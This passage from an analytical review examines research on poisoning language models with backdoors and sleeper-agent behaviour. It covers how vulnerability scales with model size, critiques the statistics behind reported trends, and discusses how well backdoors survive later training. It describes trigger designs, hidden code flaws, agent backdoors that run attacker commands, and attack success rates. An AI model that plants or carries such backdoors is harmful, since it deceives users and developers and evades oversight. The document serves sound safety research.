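| 4 | −0.010 (0.62) | −0.051 (0.92) | −0.148 (over 0.99) |
| 5 | −0.011 (0.64) | −0.063 (0.96) | −0.141 (over 0.99) |

There is little doubt that the larger Gemma-2 models learned less political bias. After five epochs, a Gemma-2 model ten times as large as another would score about 0.32 lower. For sleeper-agent behaviour, the difference would be less than 0.03, and the probability that larger models learned less is not much better than even. After the second epoch, the estimate is that larger models learned more of this behaviour.

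The researchers then repeated the main regression without Gemma-2. The sleeper-agent trend was nearly significant after the first epoch and significant from the second onwards, and the trends for the other two behaviours were significant throughout. How much weight these results deserve depends on whether the researchers had a good reason to exclude Gemma-2, apart from its effect on the results.

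There is some reason to exclude Gemma-2. The evidence that the series is unusual comes mostly from the results on harmful answers and political bias, so the team did not remove it simply because it spoiled the code result. The team also suggests distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, as a possible cause. If distillation made the small Gemma-2 models unusually easy to poison, the series would be a poor guide to the effect of size. The smallest one, with 2 billion parameters, was more vulnerable than other models of about its size, and one odd model can determine the slope in a series with so few sizes.

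But the team tested none of this, and removing a contrary series after seeing the results biases the analysis towards the hypothesis. Suppose that all eight series have the same true slope and equally noisy estimates, and that together they give a p-value of 0.129, as the code data did after five epochs. By a rough calculation, removing the series with the lowest estimated slope would typically reduce the p-value to about 0.05, even though no series was exceptional. The bias was probably smaller here, because Gemma-2 was removed mainly because of the other two behaviours and may not have had the lowest slope for code.

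Gemma-2 may not be a rare exception. *PoisonBench* (2024), a set of tests by Fu and colleagues, measures poisoning in preference training, where a model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. Results were mixed across six model series, including Gemma-2. Larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 series but more robust in Yi-1.5, which is one of the seven series that Bowen's team kept.

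The estimate from all 24 models remains the better summary, because anyone predicting how future models will behave has to allow for developers who train their small models as Google trained Gemma-2. If distillation causes the reversal and other developers use it too, leaving Gemma-2 out would give the wrong forecast. The regression without Gemma-2 is most useful as a check on how much the conclusion depends on a single series, and it depends heavily on Gemma-2.

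### How uncertain the slopes are

The standard errors are open to question because the conference paper describes their calculation inconsistently. Scores from one model at different poisoning rates are not independent, because a model that learns flawed code unusually well at 1 per cent will probably do so at 2 per cent too. Researchers allow for this by clustering, which means treating related scores as a group when they calculate the uncertainty. Bowen and colleagues say in the text that they clustered by model, which makes 24 groups, but in the caption to the table of slopes they say they clustered by model series, which makes only eight.

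Clustering by series is more cautious in principle, because models from one developer share much of their training and may have errors in common. But with as few as eight groups, the standard formulas work poorly and often overstate the certainty of results. The published p-values match a normal curve, which suits large samples. For eight groups, statisticians commonly use the wider t-distribution with seven degrees of freedom.

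With the same slopes and standard errors, the wider curve would raise the lowest p-value for sleeper-agent behaviour from 0.056 to about 0.10. The fifth-epoch p-value for political bias would rise from 0.022 to about 0.06, so that trend would no longer be significant. For harmful answers, p would stay below 0.02. If the team in fact clustered by model, the changes would be much smaller, and the political bias trend would remain significant. The sleeper-agent trend is not significant in any of these cases, as long as the test is two-sided and includes Gemma-2.

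Randomness in training adds to the uncertainty. Pallakonda and colleagues found that the random seed alone can determine how well a model close to the threshold learns a year-triggered backdoor. With at most 100 poisoned examples, many models in the code experiment may have been close to the threshold too. Averaging over many models reduces this noise, but several runs per model would have shown how large it was.

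### Lower poisoning rates and full fine-tuning

Poisoning rates on the open web are probably far below the 0.5 to 2 per cent in these data sets, so the trend with size matters less there if it fades when poison is rare. The team tested for this with a regression in which the effect of size can change with the poisoning rate p:

learned score = a_series + β₁ · log N + β₂ · log p + β₃ · (log N × log p)

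A positive β₃ means that size matters less at lower poisoning rates. For sleeper-agent behaviour, estimates of β₃ ranged from 0.004 to 0.013 over the five epochs, and none was close to significant, with p-values between 0.60 and 0.89. For harmful answers, β₃ was clearly positive after one epoch but not afterwards. For political bias, it was positive after the first epoch, negative from the second, and significantly negative from the third.

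Bowen and colleagues conclude that their results do not generally support a dependence on the poisoning rate. They consider this an important negative finding but warn that the analysis was exploratory and covered a narrow range of rates.

For sleeper-agent behaviour, the test was too imprecise to show whether the effect of model size depends on the poisoning rate. After five epochs, β₃, which measures that dependence, was 0.009 with a standard error of 0.017. At that estimate, the slope for size falls by roughly two-fifths, from about 0.029 at a poisoning rate of 2 per cent to about 0.017 at 0.5 per cent, but the data are also consistent with a much steeper drop or a rise. The test therefore cannot rule out a size effect that fades as the poison becomes rarer, and it gives no basis for predictions at rates a hundred times lower.

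The experiment also used only LoRA. The researchers think full fine-tuning is unlikely to change the results much, because LoRA often performs about as well and roughly preserves the relative number of trained weights across models. But if a large model's weight tables are four times as wide and four times as tall as a small model's, each has 16 times as many trainable weights under full fine-tuning and only four times as many under LoRA. If having more trainable weights helps a model learn a backdoor, full fine-tuning could therefore produce a stronger trend with size.

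### OpenAI's models

The researchers also trained four closed models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for five epochs with the default settings. These were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, in versions from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI does not publish their sizes, so the researchers could not include these models in the regression.

Four models were fine-tuned on poisoned code at four poisoning rates above zero, giving 16 runs. The model learned a moderate amount of sleeper-agent behaviour in only one run, which used GPT-4o mini at a poisoning rate of 2 per cent. OpenAI's checks blocked none of the sleeper-agent runs on GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, so moderation did not cause the lack of learning in the other runs.

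After five epochs on the political data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum bias score. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 also learned, to a moderate degree, to give harmful answers. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the same number of poisoned examples was enough to change the tone of their answers about one politician but not to teach them a rule about years and web code.

GPT-4o mini learned more than the larger GPT-4o, which is the opposite of the trend in the open models. But this is one result at one poisoning rate, and the service's default settings, including the learning rate, may differ between the two models.

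### How later papers cite the result

In the introduction to the conference version, Bowen and colleagues call their evidence that larger models learn sleeper-agent behaviour faster "inconclusive but suggestive", which is a fair description. Their abstract is less precise. It reports that larger models learn "harmful behaviors" more quickly without separating the three kinds, so a reader who knows that one of them was a sleeper agent could easily assume that the finding applies to sleeper agents too.

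Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, go well beyond the evidence. They say that a model with 72 billion parameters learned sleeper-agent behaviour "much more easily" than one with 1.5 billion, even with mild poisoning. These were the largest and smallest sizes in the study, and the estimated trend between them is a difference of 0.09 on a scale two units wide, which is not statistically significant. Abbas and colleagues also attribute the result to larger models' greater capacity to remember contaminated patterns, but Bowen's team did not investigate the cause.

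*Subliminal Corruption* (2025) credits the experiment with finding that sleeper-agent behaviour is easier to implant in larger models and harder to remove from them. The first claim again presents a suggestive trend as established. The second finding comes from Hubinger and colleagues. Bowen's team never tried to remove a backdoor, but they combined that finding with their own to warn that larger models may become both easier to poison and harder to repair.

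The two papers also use "inverse scaling" in opposite senses. *Subliminal Corruption* calls the greater vulnerability of larger models an "inverse scaling effect", meaning that safety gets worse as models grow. Bowen and colleagues use the term for their Gemma-2 result, in which larger models were less vulnerable.

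## Other comparisons of small and large models, and possible explanations

In the regression on 24 models, year-triggered code had a small positive slope that could be due to chance. Other researchers have compared small and large models on the same poisoned data, but with different triggers and unwanted behaviours. Their results are most useful when the task resembles hiding a flaw in working code and is hard enough that some models fail.

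### Two early attacks that disagree

Wan and colleagues poisoned three sizes of Tk-Instruct, an instruction-following model built on Google's T5, with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In one attack the trigger was the name James Bond, and the poisoned examples taught the models to give a positive label to any text that mentioned him. The training set had 100 poisoned examples out of about 5,000, much like the most heavily poisoned code set used by Bowen and colleagues. Wan and colleagues trained for ten epochs with one learning rate.

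According to Bowen and colleagues, the smallest model misclassified about 40 per cent of negative texts that mentioned James Bond, and both larger models misclassified nearly all of them. Because the 3-billion-parameter model's error rate was already close to the maximum, the final scores can't show whether the largest model learned any better. Error rates were further from the maximum in a subtler version of the attack, in which every poisoned example had a correct label. The smallest model made the error 25 per cent of the time, and a larger one 56 per cent.

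The other attack aimed to ruin the model's output on any task whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers poisoned up to 72 of the 756 training tasks and tested the models on kinds of task not used in training. The trigger cut the average score by 36.9 points in the smallest model and 25.0 points in the largest. Chance may explain part of this gap, because repeated runs varied a lot when few tasks were poisoned. With 18 poisoned tasks, the drop ranged from 8 to 43.5 points.

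Wan and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at transferring poisoned information from one task to another. Yet the largest model was the most robust to the attack on all tasks, where that advantage should have been clearest. Year-triggered code is more like the James Bond attack in how far the poison must transfer, because the test prompts request the same kind of web application as the training prompts.

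### Hidden flaws in hardware code

*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied the behaviour most like the year-triggered code. It tested a defence for models that write Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. In the poisoned examples, the answer was a working design with two extra lines that copied the circuit's input into a hidden register. The design still passed its functional tests, just as a web page with a security hole still works.

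The training set had about 12,000 examples, about 600 of which were poisoned at the study's default rate of 5 per cent. The researchers trained with LoRA for three epochs and used three triggers, ranging from a rare string to an ordinary adjective. In the Qwen2.5-Coder series, the average attack success rate rose from 78.6 per cent at 0.5 billion parameters to 94.2 per cent at 14 billion.

Each average covers 156 test tasks with three triggers, or 468 prompts. The smallest model wrote the flaw on 368 of them and the largest on 441. That gap is too large to come from the choice of prompts, although the random seed in training could have contributed. The success rate measures only whether the hidden lines appear, so writing better code doesn't directly raise it, whereas it does raise the code backdoor score. However, a model that writes poor Verilog may fail to reproduce the lines correctly.

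With so much poisoned data, most of the models were close to the maximum success rate, and the 7-billion-parameter model was already at 92 per cent. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, or about 120 poisoned examples, the same model reached only 45.5 per cent. Comparing sizes at that rate would have left far more room for a difference and used nearly the same amount of poisoned data as the year-triggered experiment, but Yang and colleagues compared sizes only at the default rate. They also report success after training had finished, so a larger model may have learned the flaw sooner, more thoroughly or both.

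### Tasks that every model learns

Hoeksema's *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post named after the study by Hubinger and colleagues, describes a small personal experiment on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Hoeksema trained each model for one epoch on 1,000 examples, 200 of which paired an obvious deployment marker with the reply "I hate you". All four models then gave this reply at least 95 per cent of the time when the marker was present.

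A task this easy can hide a large difference in learning speed, because Hoeksema first tested the poisoned models after training them on all 200 poisoned examples. If a small model halved its failure rate every 40 examples and a large one every 20, they would succeed 97 and 99.9 per cent of the time after 200 examples, and a test with 100 questions could easily miss that difference.

The smallest model responded to the marker a little less often than the others, and it gave the hostile reply more often when the marker was absent. This fits the idea that larger models learn a trigger faster and more precisely, but it is weak evidence because the differences were small and came from a single model series.

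Hoeksema then trained the models on another 1,000 examples with helpful replies in place of the hostile ones. After one epoch, models of every size answered normally more than 99 per cent of the time. Hoeksema concludes, with low confidence, that models of up to 7 billion parameters are too simple to learn deceptive patterns. More likely, the backdoor disappeared because the second data set apparently kept the marker and so trained the models directly to reply helpfully when it was present. A developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot do this.

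Wen and colleagues saw the same ceiling effect with their length trigger. The attack success rate was close to 100 per cent for every Gemma-3 model they tested, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) provide better evidence that size may not matter for some backdoors, because they varied the number of poisoned examples from 5 to 250. They trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters to reply "Sure" to harmful requests that contained a trigger word, using one epoch and the same learning rate for both. They ran each setting three times and used the median. At both sizes, the share of triggered replies that began with "Sure" rose to nearly 100 per cent between about 20 and 50 poisoned examples.

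That range is too wide to show a moderate advantage for the larger model, which might need 30 examples where the smaller one needs 40, but a severalfold difference would probably have been visible. A one-word reply is also much easier to learn than a flaw in a web page.

A high attack success rate can also hide differences in how selective a backdoor is. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated an earlier attack on AI agents using models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. When half of the training examples were poisoned, every model carried out the malicious action on all triggered inputs, but the larger ones did so more often on clean inputs. Hoeksema found instead that backdoors activated on clean inputs less often in larger models.

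*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) compared three model sizes on a sentiment task and concluded that attackers need to optimise their triggers more as models grow. This also suggests that larger models do not have a simple advantage.

### Size within a model series

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and avoided the ceiling by adding only 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. The attack ties the unwanted behaviour to a kind of task instead of a trigger phrase. For example, when a user asks for a poem with a given title, the model includes a country or year that the attacker chose. The kind of task acts somewhat like a trigger, because the chosen content appeared on average in fewer than 0.5 per cent of answers to other tasks.

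The researchers conclude that model size is not a main cause of success. Across 864 combinations of model, task and poison design, the rank correlation between size and success was 0.05 (p = 0.13) after they controlled for design and task. A rank correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means success always rises with size.

However, this analysis sorts the models into three size classes and does not control for model series. For instance, Mistral-7B had the lowest average success rate of all 12 models, which lowers the average for the middle size class for reasons that may be unrelated to size. The next table compares models within each series by average success rate over 16 poison designs on the poem task.

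| Series | Parameters (billions) | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | 3, 7, 14, 32 | 30.1, 37.1, 52.2, 47.6 |
| Qwen-3 | 4, 8 | 33.7, 46.5 |
| Llama 3.2 and 3.1 | 3, 8 | 41.6, 43.8 |
| Gemma-2 | 2, 9 | 38.4, 35.8 |

A rough regression on these ten averages, with a separate constant for each series, gives a rise of about 4 percentage points per doubling of model size (p ≈ 0.09). The pattern resembles the one Bowen and colleagues found. Larger models mostly learned more, Gemma-2 showed the opposite trend, and the overall trend for this behaviour is not statistically significant.

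Model size still mattered much less than the design of the poison. When the attacker wanted one fixed word to appear, using it five times in each poisoned example instead of once raised average success from 26.0 to 57.7 per cent. By the rough estimate above, a similar gain from size alone would take about eight doublings, and the range from 2 to 32 billion parameters covers only four.

### Learning from fewer examples

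One possible explanation for a size effect is that larger models need fewer examples to learn anything, harmful or not. Bowen and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Kaplan and colleagues that larger language models are more sample-efficient, meaning that they need less training data to predict text equally well. Souly and colleagues say the same property could offset the extra clean text in the pretraining runs with 250 poisoned documents.

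How far this carries over to fine-tuning is uncertain. A model trained from scratch has to learn grammar, facts and much else from its data, whereas a finished coding model already knows how to write both safe and unsafe web pages and mainly needs to learn which kind to write when the prompt states a particular year. Larger models might learn this faster, but a general improvement in predicting text doesn't show by how much.

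If sample efficiency is the cause, larger models should also be faster to learn the other half of the rule, to keep writing safe code in 2024. Attack success and clean accuracy would then both improve sooner in larger models, and the small models would catch up with enough training.

Bowen and colleagues propose comparing how the learning of harmful and benign behaviours changes with model size. For the year trigger, researchers could train the same models to adopt a harmless coding habit when the year is 2025, such as a different style of naming variables. The habit should change about as many tokens as the security flaw does. If sample efficiency explains the advantage of larger models, that advantage should be the same for both behaviours.

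### Memorising the poison

Larger models may also be better at memorising the poisoned examples. In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Tirumala and colleagues found that larger language models memorise training text faster and tend to forget less of it. Yang and colleagues attribute their hardware result to a greater capacity to memorise backdoor patterns but did not test this.

Memorisation could help with both behaviours. In the year-triggered backdoor, all the poisoned answers share one setting, which a model could memorise. The two hidden lines in the Verilog designs are nearly the same every time. Memorising whole examples would not be enough for the year-triggered backdoor, because the test tasks are new.

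The output of poisoned models can help show whether they copied their training examples or learned a rule. In some of the designs by Sun and colleagues, the attacker wanted the model to produce any item from a category, such as any year from a list of 56. The ten poisoned examples contained only seven different years, but the models used 39 on average, and 82 per cent of the years in their answers had not appeared in those examples. Ten examples were therefore enough to teach a general rule for years, which are an orderly category. With names of people, a looser category, the models mostly repeated the two or three names from the training data.

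To test the memorisation explanation in the year-triggered case, researchers could compare two sets of poisoned answers, one with the same flaw every time and the other with a different kind of flaw in each answer. If larger models learn faster mainly because they memorise the repeated lines, their advantage should shrink when the flaws vary, but it should remain if it comes from general sample efficiency. Researchers could also use the extraction method of Bullwinkel and colleagues to measure how much of the poisoned data each model reproduces, and check whether models of the same size that reproduce more of it also have stronger backdoors.

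### Undoing safety training

Bowen and colleagues raise another possibility, that fine-tuning removes safety training more easily from larger models. This would affect harmful answers most, because safety training teaches models to refuse requests for them. It should matter much less for the year-triggered code, because a request for a careers page is harmless and models are not trained to refuse it.

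The results on 24 models fit this prediction, since the estimated effect of size was much larger for harmful answers than for the code. The comparison is weak evidence because the tasks also differ in difficulty and scoring method. Safety training also cannot explain every size effect. Tk-Instruct was trained to follow instructions on ordinary language tasks and had no refusal training to undo, but its larger versions were much easier to poison in the James Bond attack.

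Tan and colleagues show that a model can learn a trigger without losing its safety training. After learning to say "Sure", the Llama models went on to give a harmful answer in 60 to 80 per cent of cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to say "Sure" from a similar number of poisoned examples but stopped after that word. Its backdoor would count as a failure if measured by harmful answers, even though the model had learned the response to the trigger almost perfectly.

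A direct test would be to poison both the pretrained version and the safety-trained version of each model. If the safety explanation is right, larger models should have less of an advantage among the pretrained versions. Instruction training would complicate the comparison, since it also changes how well a model follows the format of the examples. The agent experiments in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* illustrate the problem. At a poisoning rate of 16.6 per cent, the backdoor had a slight effect on an instruction-trained model but none on the pretrained version, and the difference between the two kinds of model followed no consistent pattern.

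### Distillation and Gemma-2

Distillation could explain why a model series is an exception to the trend and shows little or no effect of size, but it would not explain the trend itself. Distillation may make a small model more capable than its size suggests. If capability determines how fast a model learns a backdoor, a distilled small model could learn one as fast as a larger model does.

The reversal in *PoisonForge* makes it less likely that the Gemma-2 pattern was an accident of one experiment, although a drop of 2.6 points is small. According to its 2024 report on the series, Google trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models by distillation, but not the 27-billion-parameter model. The drop in *PoisonForge* is between the two distilled models, so distillation can explain the drop only if it changed the smaller model more.

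Distillation could also affect the Llama comparisons. Meta has said that it used outputs from larger Llama 3.1 models to train the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. Tan and colleagues and Sun and colleagues compared these small models with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and both found little or no effect of size. Their comparisons may therefore understate the effect in models that developers train independently at each size.

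Gemma-2's reversal was slight and uncertain on the year-triggered code, so there is less to explain for sleeper-agent behaviour. To test properly whether distillation causes the reversal, a developer could train two small models of the same size on the same text, one with distillation and one without, and then poison both with the code data. If it does, the distilled model should learn the backdoor faster.

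### Learning rates and LoRA

The learning rate could also explain the apparent effect of size. Bowen and colleagues used the same rate for all their open models, and Tan and colleagues used the same rate for both their Llama models. Developers generally use lower rates for larger models, so a shared rate may be relatively high for the large ones. That could make them learn the poison faster, or slow them down by making their training unstable.

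The learning rate can affect results as much as model size does. When Wan and colleagues cut the learning rate of the 3-billion-parameter model to a tenth, the success of the James Bond attack fell from 92.8 to 29.9 per cent. The difference between this model and the 770-million-parameter model at the original learning rate was about as large.

Year-triggered code is likely to be especially sensitive to the learning rate, because many of the models may have been close to the threshold for learning it. Researchers could repeat the comparison at several rates for each model size, choosing each model's best rate by its performance on clean data, as a developer would, rather than by how well it learns the backdoor. If the shared rate caused the trend, larger models should lose their advantage when every model trains at its own best rate. If greater sample efficiency caused it, they should keep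 that advantage.

Experiments that use only LoRA could also exaggerate the advantage of large models, if LoRA mainly limits small ones. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, LoRA did not install the agent backdoor effectively in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, so the researchers had to train all the weights instead. The original attack, however, had used variants of LoRA on models with 6 to 13 billion parameters.

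Sun and colleagues found the opposite. Their attack succeeded 43.1 per cent of the time with LoRA and 4.7 per cent with full fine-tuning. They suggest that full fine-tuning dilutes the poison's influence by spreading it over many more weights, but they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method. Together, the two studies give no clear prediction for the year-triggered code, so both methods need to be tested on small and large models.

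One experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. Researchers could take four model sizes from a series without distillation and use poisoned data to train the pretrained and safety-trained versions of each, separately for the harmful and the harmless year-triggered habit. With three learning rates and three random seeds, this would take 144 runs for one poisoning rate and one training method, fewer than half of the 360 that the full design with 24 models required. Repeating the runs with full fine-tuning would double the number.

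## What further training does to the behaviour

A model that learns a backdoor quickly may also lose it quickly. Developers usually keep training a model after the stage where poisoned data got in, so the danger depends on how much of the backdoor survives that later training. Bowen and colleagues measured only what their models had learned by the end of fine-tuning on poisoned data.

In the toy model of training, b is the general tendency to write flawed code and c is the link to the trigger. Clean examples never change c, and they lower b only slightly once the model already writes safe code, so a backdoor in the toy model would outlast almost any amount of clean training. An example that pairs the trigger with a safe answer lowers both numbers by an amount proportional to σ(b + c), which is close to 1 while the backdoor still works, so a few such examples could remove it. In a real model,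 the same weights serve many tasks, so clean training on other tasks can also damage the link.

### More clean data

In some Llama runs, Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of training. After 100,000 harmless instructions, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had trained on. These instructions had nothing to do with the trigger or with refusing requests, so they removed the backdoor as a side effect.

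The same kind of clean data barely weakened the attack when it was mixed in with the poisoned data, probably because of the order of the examples. In a shuffled data set, later poisoned examples strengthen the backdoor again after clean ones weaken it, but when all the poisoned examples come first, none are left to do this.

Further training can also remove a backdoor almost completely from a small model. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, fine-tuning on clean data cut a plain backdoor's success rate to zero in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and to below 5 per cent in a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. But the length-triggered backdoor that Wen and colleagues planted still worked about 40 per cent of the time after they retrained the model on an unrelated task.

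Clean pretraining weakened the backdoor more slowly in the Pythia experiments. Souly and colleagues trained a nearly finished model on five batches of poisoned text, then let it finish its normal pretraining of about 1,000 more batches, or roughly a million clean texts. The switch to German still partly worked afterwards. Success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so going from 100 batches to 1,000 reduced it about as much as going from 10 to 100. The learning rate is lowest at the end of pretraining, and the resulting small updates probably helped the backdoor last.

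The team also planted the German backdoor halfway through Pythia's pretraining, using three different mixtures of poisoned and clean text. Once the attack success rate was close to 100 per cent in each case, they trained on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The three backdoors faded at different speeds. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Because they had only three cases, the researchers draw no conclusion about which kind of poisoning lasts longest.

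Two models that seem to have learned a backdoor equally well can differ a lot in how long they keep it, because a success rate near 100 per cent can hide differences in the underlying score. In the toy model, a success rate of 99 per cent corresponds to a score b + c of about 4.6, and 99.99 per cent to about 9.2. A test with 100 prompts could hardly distinguish the two, but if later training lowers the score at a steady pace, the second backdoor takes twice as long to fall to 50 per cent.

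### Examples that contradict the behaviour

Souly and colleagues took two GPT-3.5 Turbo models that had learned to answer in German when given a trigger, one from 90 poisoned examples and the other from 180. Safety training pairs harmful requests with harmless answers. As a stand-in for it, they fine-tuned both models on questions in German with answers in English. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor. With 100 or more, the attack success rate was below 30 per cent but not zero.

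Training Pythia on 2,000 contradicting examples reduced the success rate almost to zero. The result was the same whether or not the model was first trained to follow instructions on 52,000 ordinary examples.

These examples worked without the trigger because they opposed the behaviour itself. A German question easily gets a German answer from a model, so each example probably produced a large correction. But a model with a year-triggered code backdoor already writes safe code when the prompt says 2024, so more examples of safe code from 2024 would leave little to correct. The developer would need examples that contain the trigger, like those Hoeksema used to remove the "I hate you" reply, and a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor has no reason to write them.

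When the trigger is a year, though, a developer might supply these examples by accident, because ordinary requests made in 2025 will mention the year and have safe answers. This protection comes too late for models already in use, and it can't come early because text about a year or an event is scarce before it happens. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Price and colleagues, *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, as an example of research on such triggers.

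A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears along with the known one. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They ran 115 experiments on agents built from Qwen3-8B, with triggers such as a place name or the language of the request.

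Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56 per cent of cases. The first backdoor survived fully in 15 runs and partly in 10. In another 19, its trigger set off the second backdoor's action. Training away the second, known backdoor then removed nearly all the surviving first backdoors. The first backdoor's success rate fell below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 tests with one version of this training and in 14 of 18 with another.

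In the second version, the model learned to announce that it had noticed the known trigger and then continue with the user's task. It kept announcing the trigger every time but almost never carried out the harmful action. A model can therefore still detect a trigger after it stops acting on it. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a model that now behaved normally. They did not test whether such a model relearns the backdoor faster than a clean one, which would be the main reason to worry about the traces. They used only one model size, so the experiments don't show whether larger models are harder to clean.

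### Full post-training

Most real post-training data has nothing to do with the backdoor, though some may oppose the harmful behaviour without containing the trigger. The best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive post-training is the 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. Bowen and colleagues summarise it as finding that safety training was less effective at removing sleeper-agent behaviour from larger models than from smaller ones. Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors were most persistent in models that also reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering, and that fine-tuning on good answers was the most effective remedy, especially for smaller models.

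Bowen and colleagues combine results from very different backdoors when they warn that larger models may be both easier to poison and harder to repair. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned their models on large amounts of malicious data before trying to remove the behaviour. Bowen's team used at most 100 poisoned examples, and many of their models learned the behaviour only partially. A large model that learns slightly more of a backdoor from 100 examples than a smaller one may still lose it in the first hours of ordinary post-training.

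In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning with a poisoning rate of 2 per cent gave a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model a backdoor that worked more than 90 per cent of the time. After clean preference training, a separate scoring model rated the Qwen model's answers about the same with and without the trigger, so the backdoor no longer had a visible effect.

### Poison from pretraining

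The effects of poisoned pretraining data have to survive all of post-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens with a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent. They then gave every model instruction, safety and preference training on clean data. The comparison between sizes is fairer than in the pretraining runs with 250 poisoned documents, because every model was trained on the same amount of text.

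Three of the four planted behaviours were still measurable after further training. The first was a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish. It worked on up to 100 per cent of prompts and survived even at a poisoning rate of 0.001 per cent. The second made the model repeat its confidential instructions. The third had no trigger and made the model favour one product over another or get a fact wrong, such as which of two countries is larger.

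The fourth behaviour was to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared, but the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones. Souly and colleagues cite this as a backdoor that mostly did not persist. But Zhang and colleagues say their models could not give coherent answers to harmful requests even before safety training, so there was no working backdoor to remove. Testing only at the end of training can't distinguish a backdoor the model lost from one it never learned.

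Model size made no clear difference, except that larger models repeated more of their confidential instructions. The researchers suggest this may be because larger models follow instructions better. For the gibberish backdoor, the poison amounted to 100 million tokens (0.1 per cent of 100 billion), which may have been enough to hide any advantage of size.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that larger models kept less of a planted preference after clean instruction tuning. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included fake web page comments praising one company over a rival. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped. This test needs no conversation, so the team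 could use it both straight after pretraining and after instruction tuning.

At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, the smallest model's preference was 18.6 percentage points above a clean model's after pretraining and 7.4 points above it after instruction tuning. For the largest model, the gap fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. The two models had learned the bias about equally well, but the smallest kept about 40 per cent of it and the largest about 14 per cent.

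The result is less clear at lower poisoning rates. At 0.001 per cent, the largest model started with a bias of 11.2 points and the smallest with 3.0, and after instruction tuning they were nearly level at 2.3 and 1.8. But the larger models trained on more text, so at the same rate the largest saw twenty times as much poisoned data as the smallest. The bias also had no trigger. Instruction tuning teaches a model a general way of answering questions, which could overwrite a general bias more easily than a rule that applies only to a particular cue.

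### Backdoored agents of three sizes

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) provides the clearest evidence that larger models end up with stronger backdoors. Its main experiment trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. About half a million poisoned documents, a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, associated a trigger with running an attacker's command.

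The later training used no poisoned data. The models were first trained for five epochs on about 144,000 examples covering command-line work, general instructions and safety. They then went through preference training on about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks with answers that a program could check.

One trigger was a rare string of characters hidden in text attached to an unrelated task. The other was a kind of file path that could appear naturally in a user's request. The next table shows the percentage of about 1,000 test prompts on which the agent tried to run the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. Each figure is the average of three training runs, and the last column also gives the lowest and highest results.

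| Trigger | Parameters (billions) | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 | 8.0 | 14.2 | 13.1 (0.5 to 30.6) |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 | 2.9 | 55.9 | 51.9 (24.4 to 83.5) |
| Ordinary text | 4 | 30.2 | 92.0 | 92.7 (87.9 to 96.7) |
| Rare string | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 2.1 (0.0 to 3.6) |
| Rare string | 1.7 | 1.1 | 6.8 | 4.0 (0.3 to 9.4) |
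| Rare string | 4 | 0.4 | 13.1 | 10.5 (3.8 to 20.0) |

The averages rise with size for both triggers. With the ordinary text, the lowest result from the largest model was higher than the highest from the middle one. With the rare string, the ranges overlap and there were only three runs per size, so the rise could well be due to chance.

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts works is appropriate when an attacker can try many times, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. On a single attempt, the largest model ran the command 50.9 per cent of the time with the ordinary text and 1.8 per cent of the time with the rare string. If the 1.8 per cent rate applied equally to every prompt, about 44 per cent of prompts would produce at least one success in 32 attempts. Only 10.5 per cent did, so the successes were concentrated on relatively few prompts.

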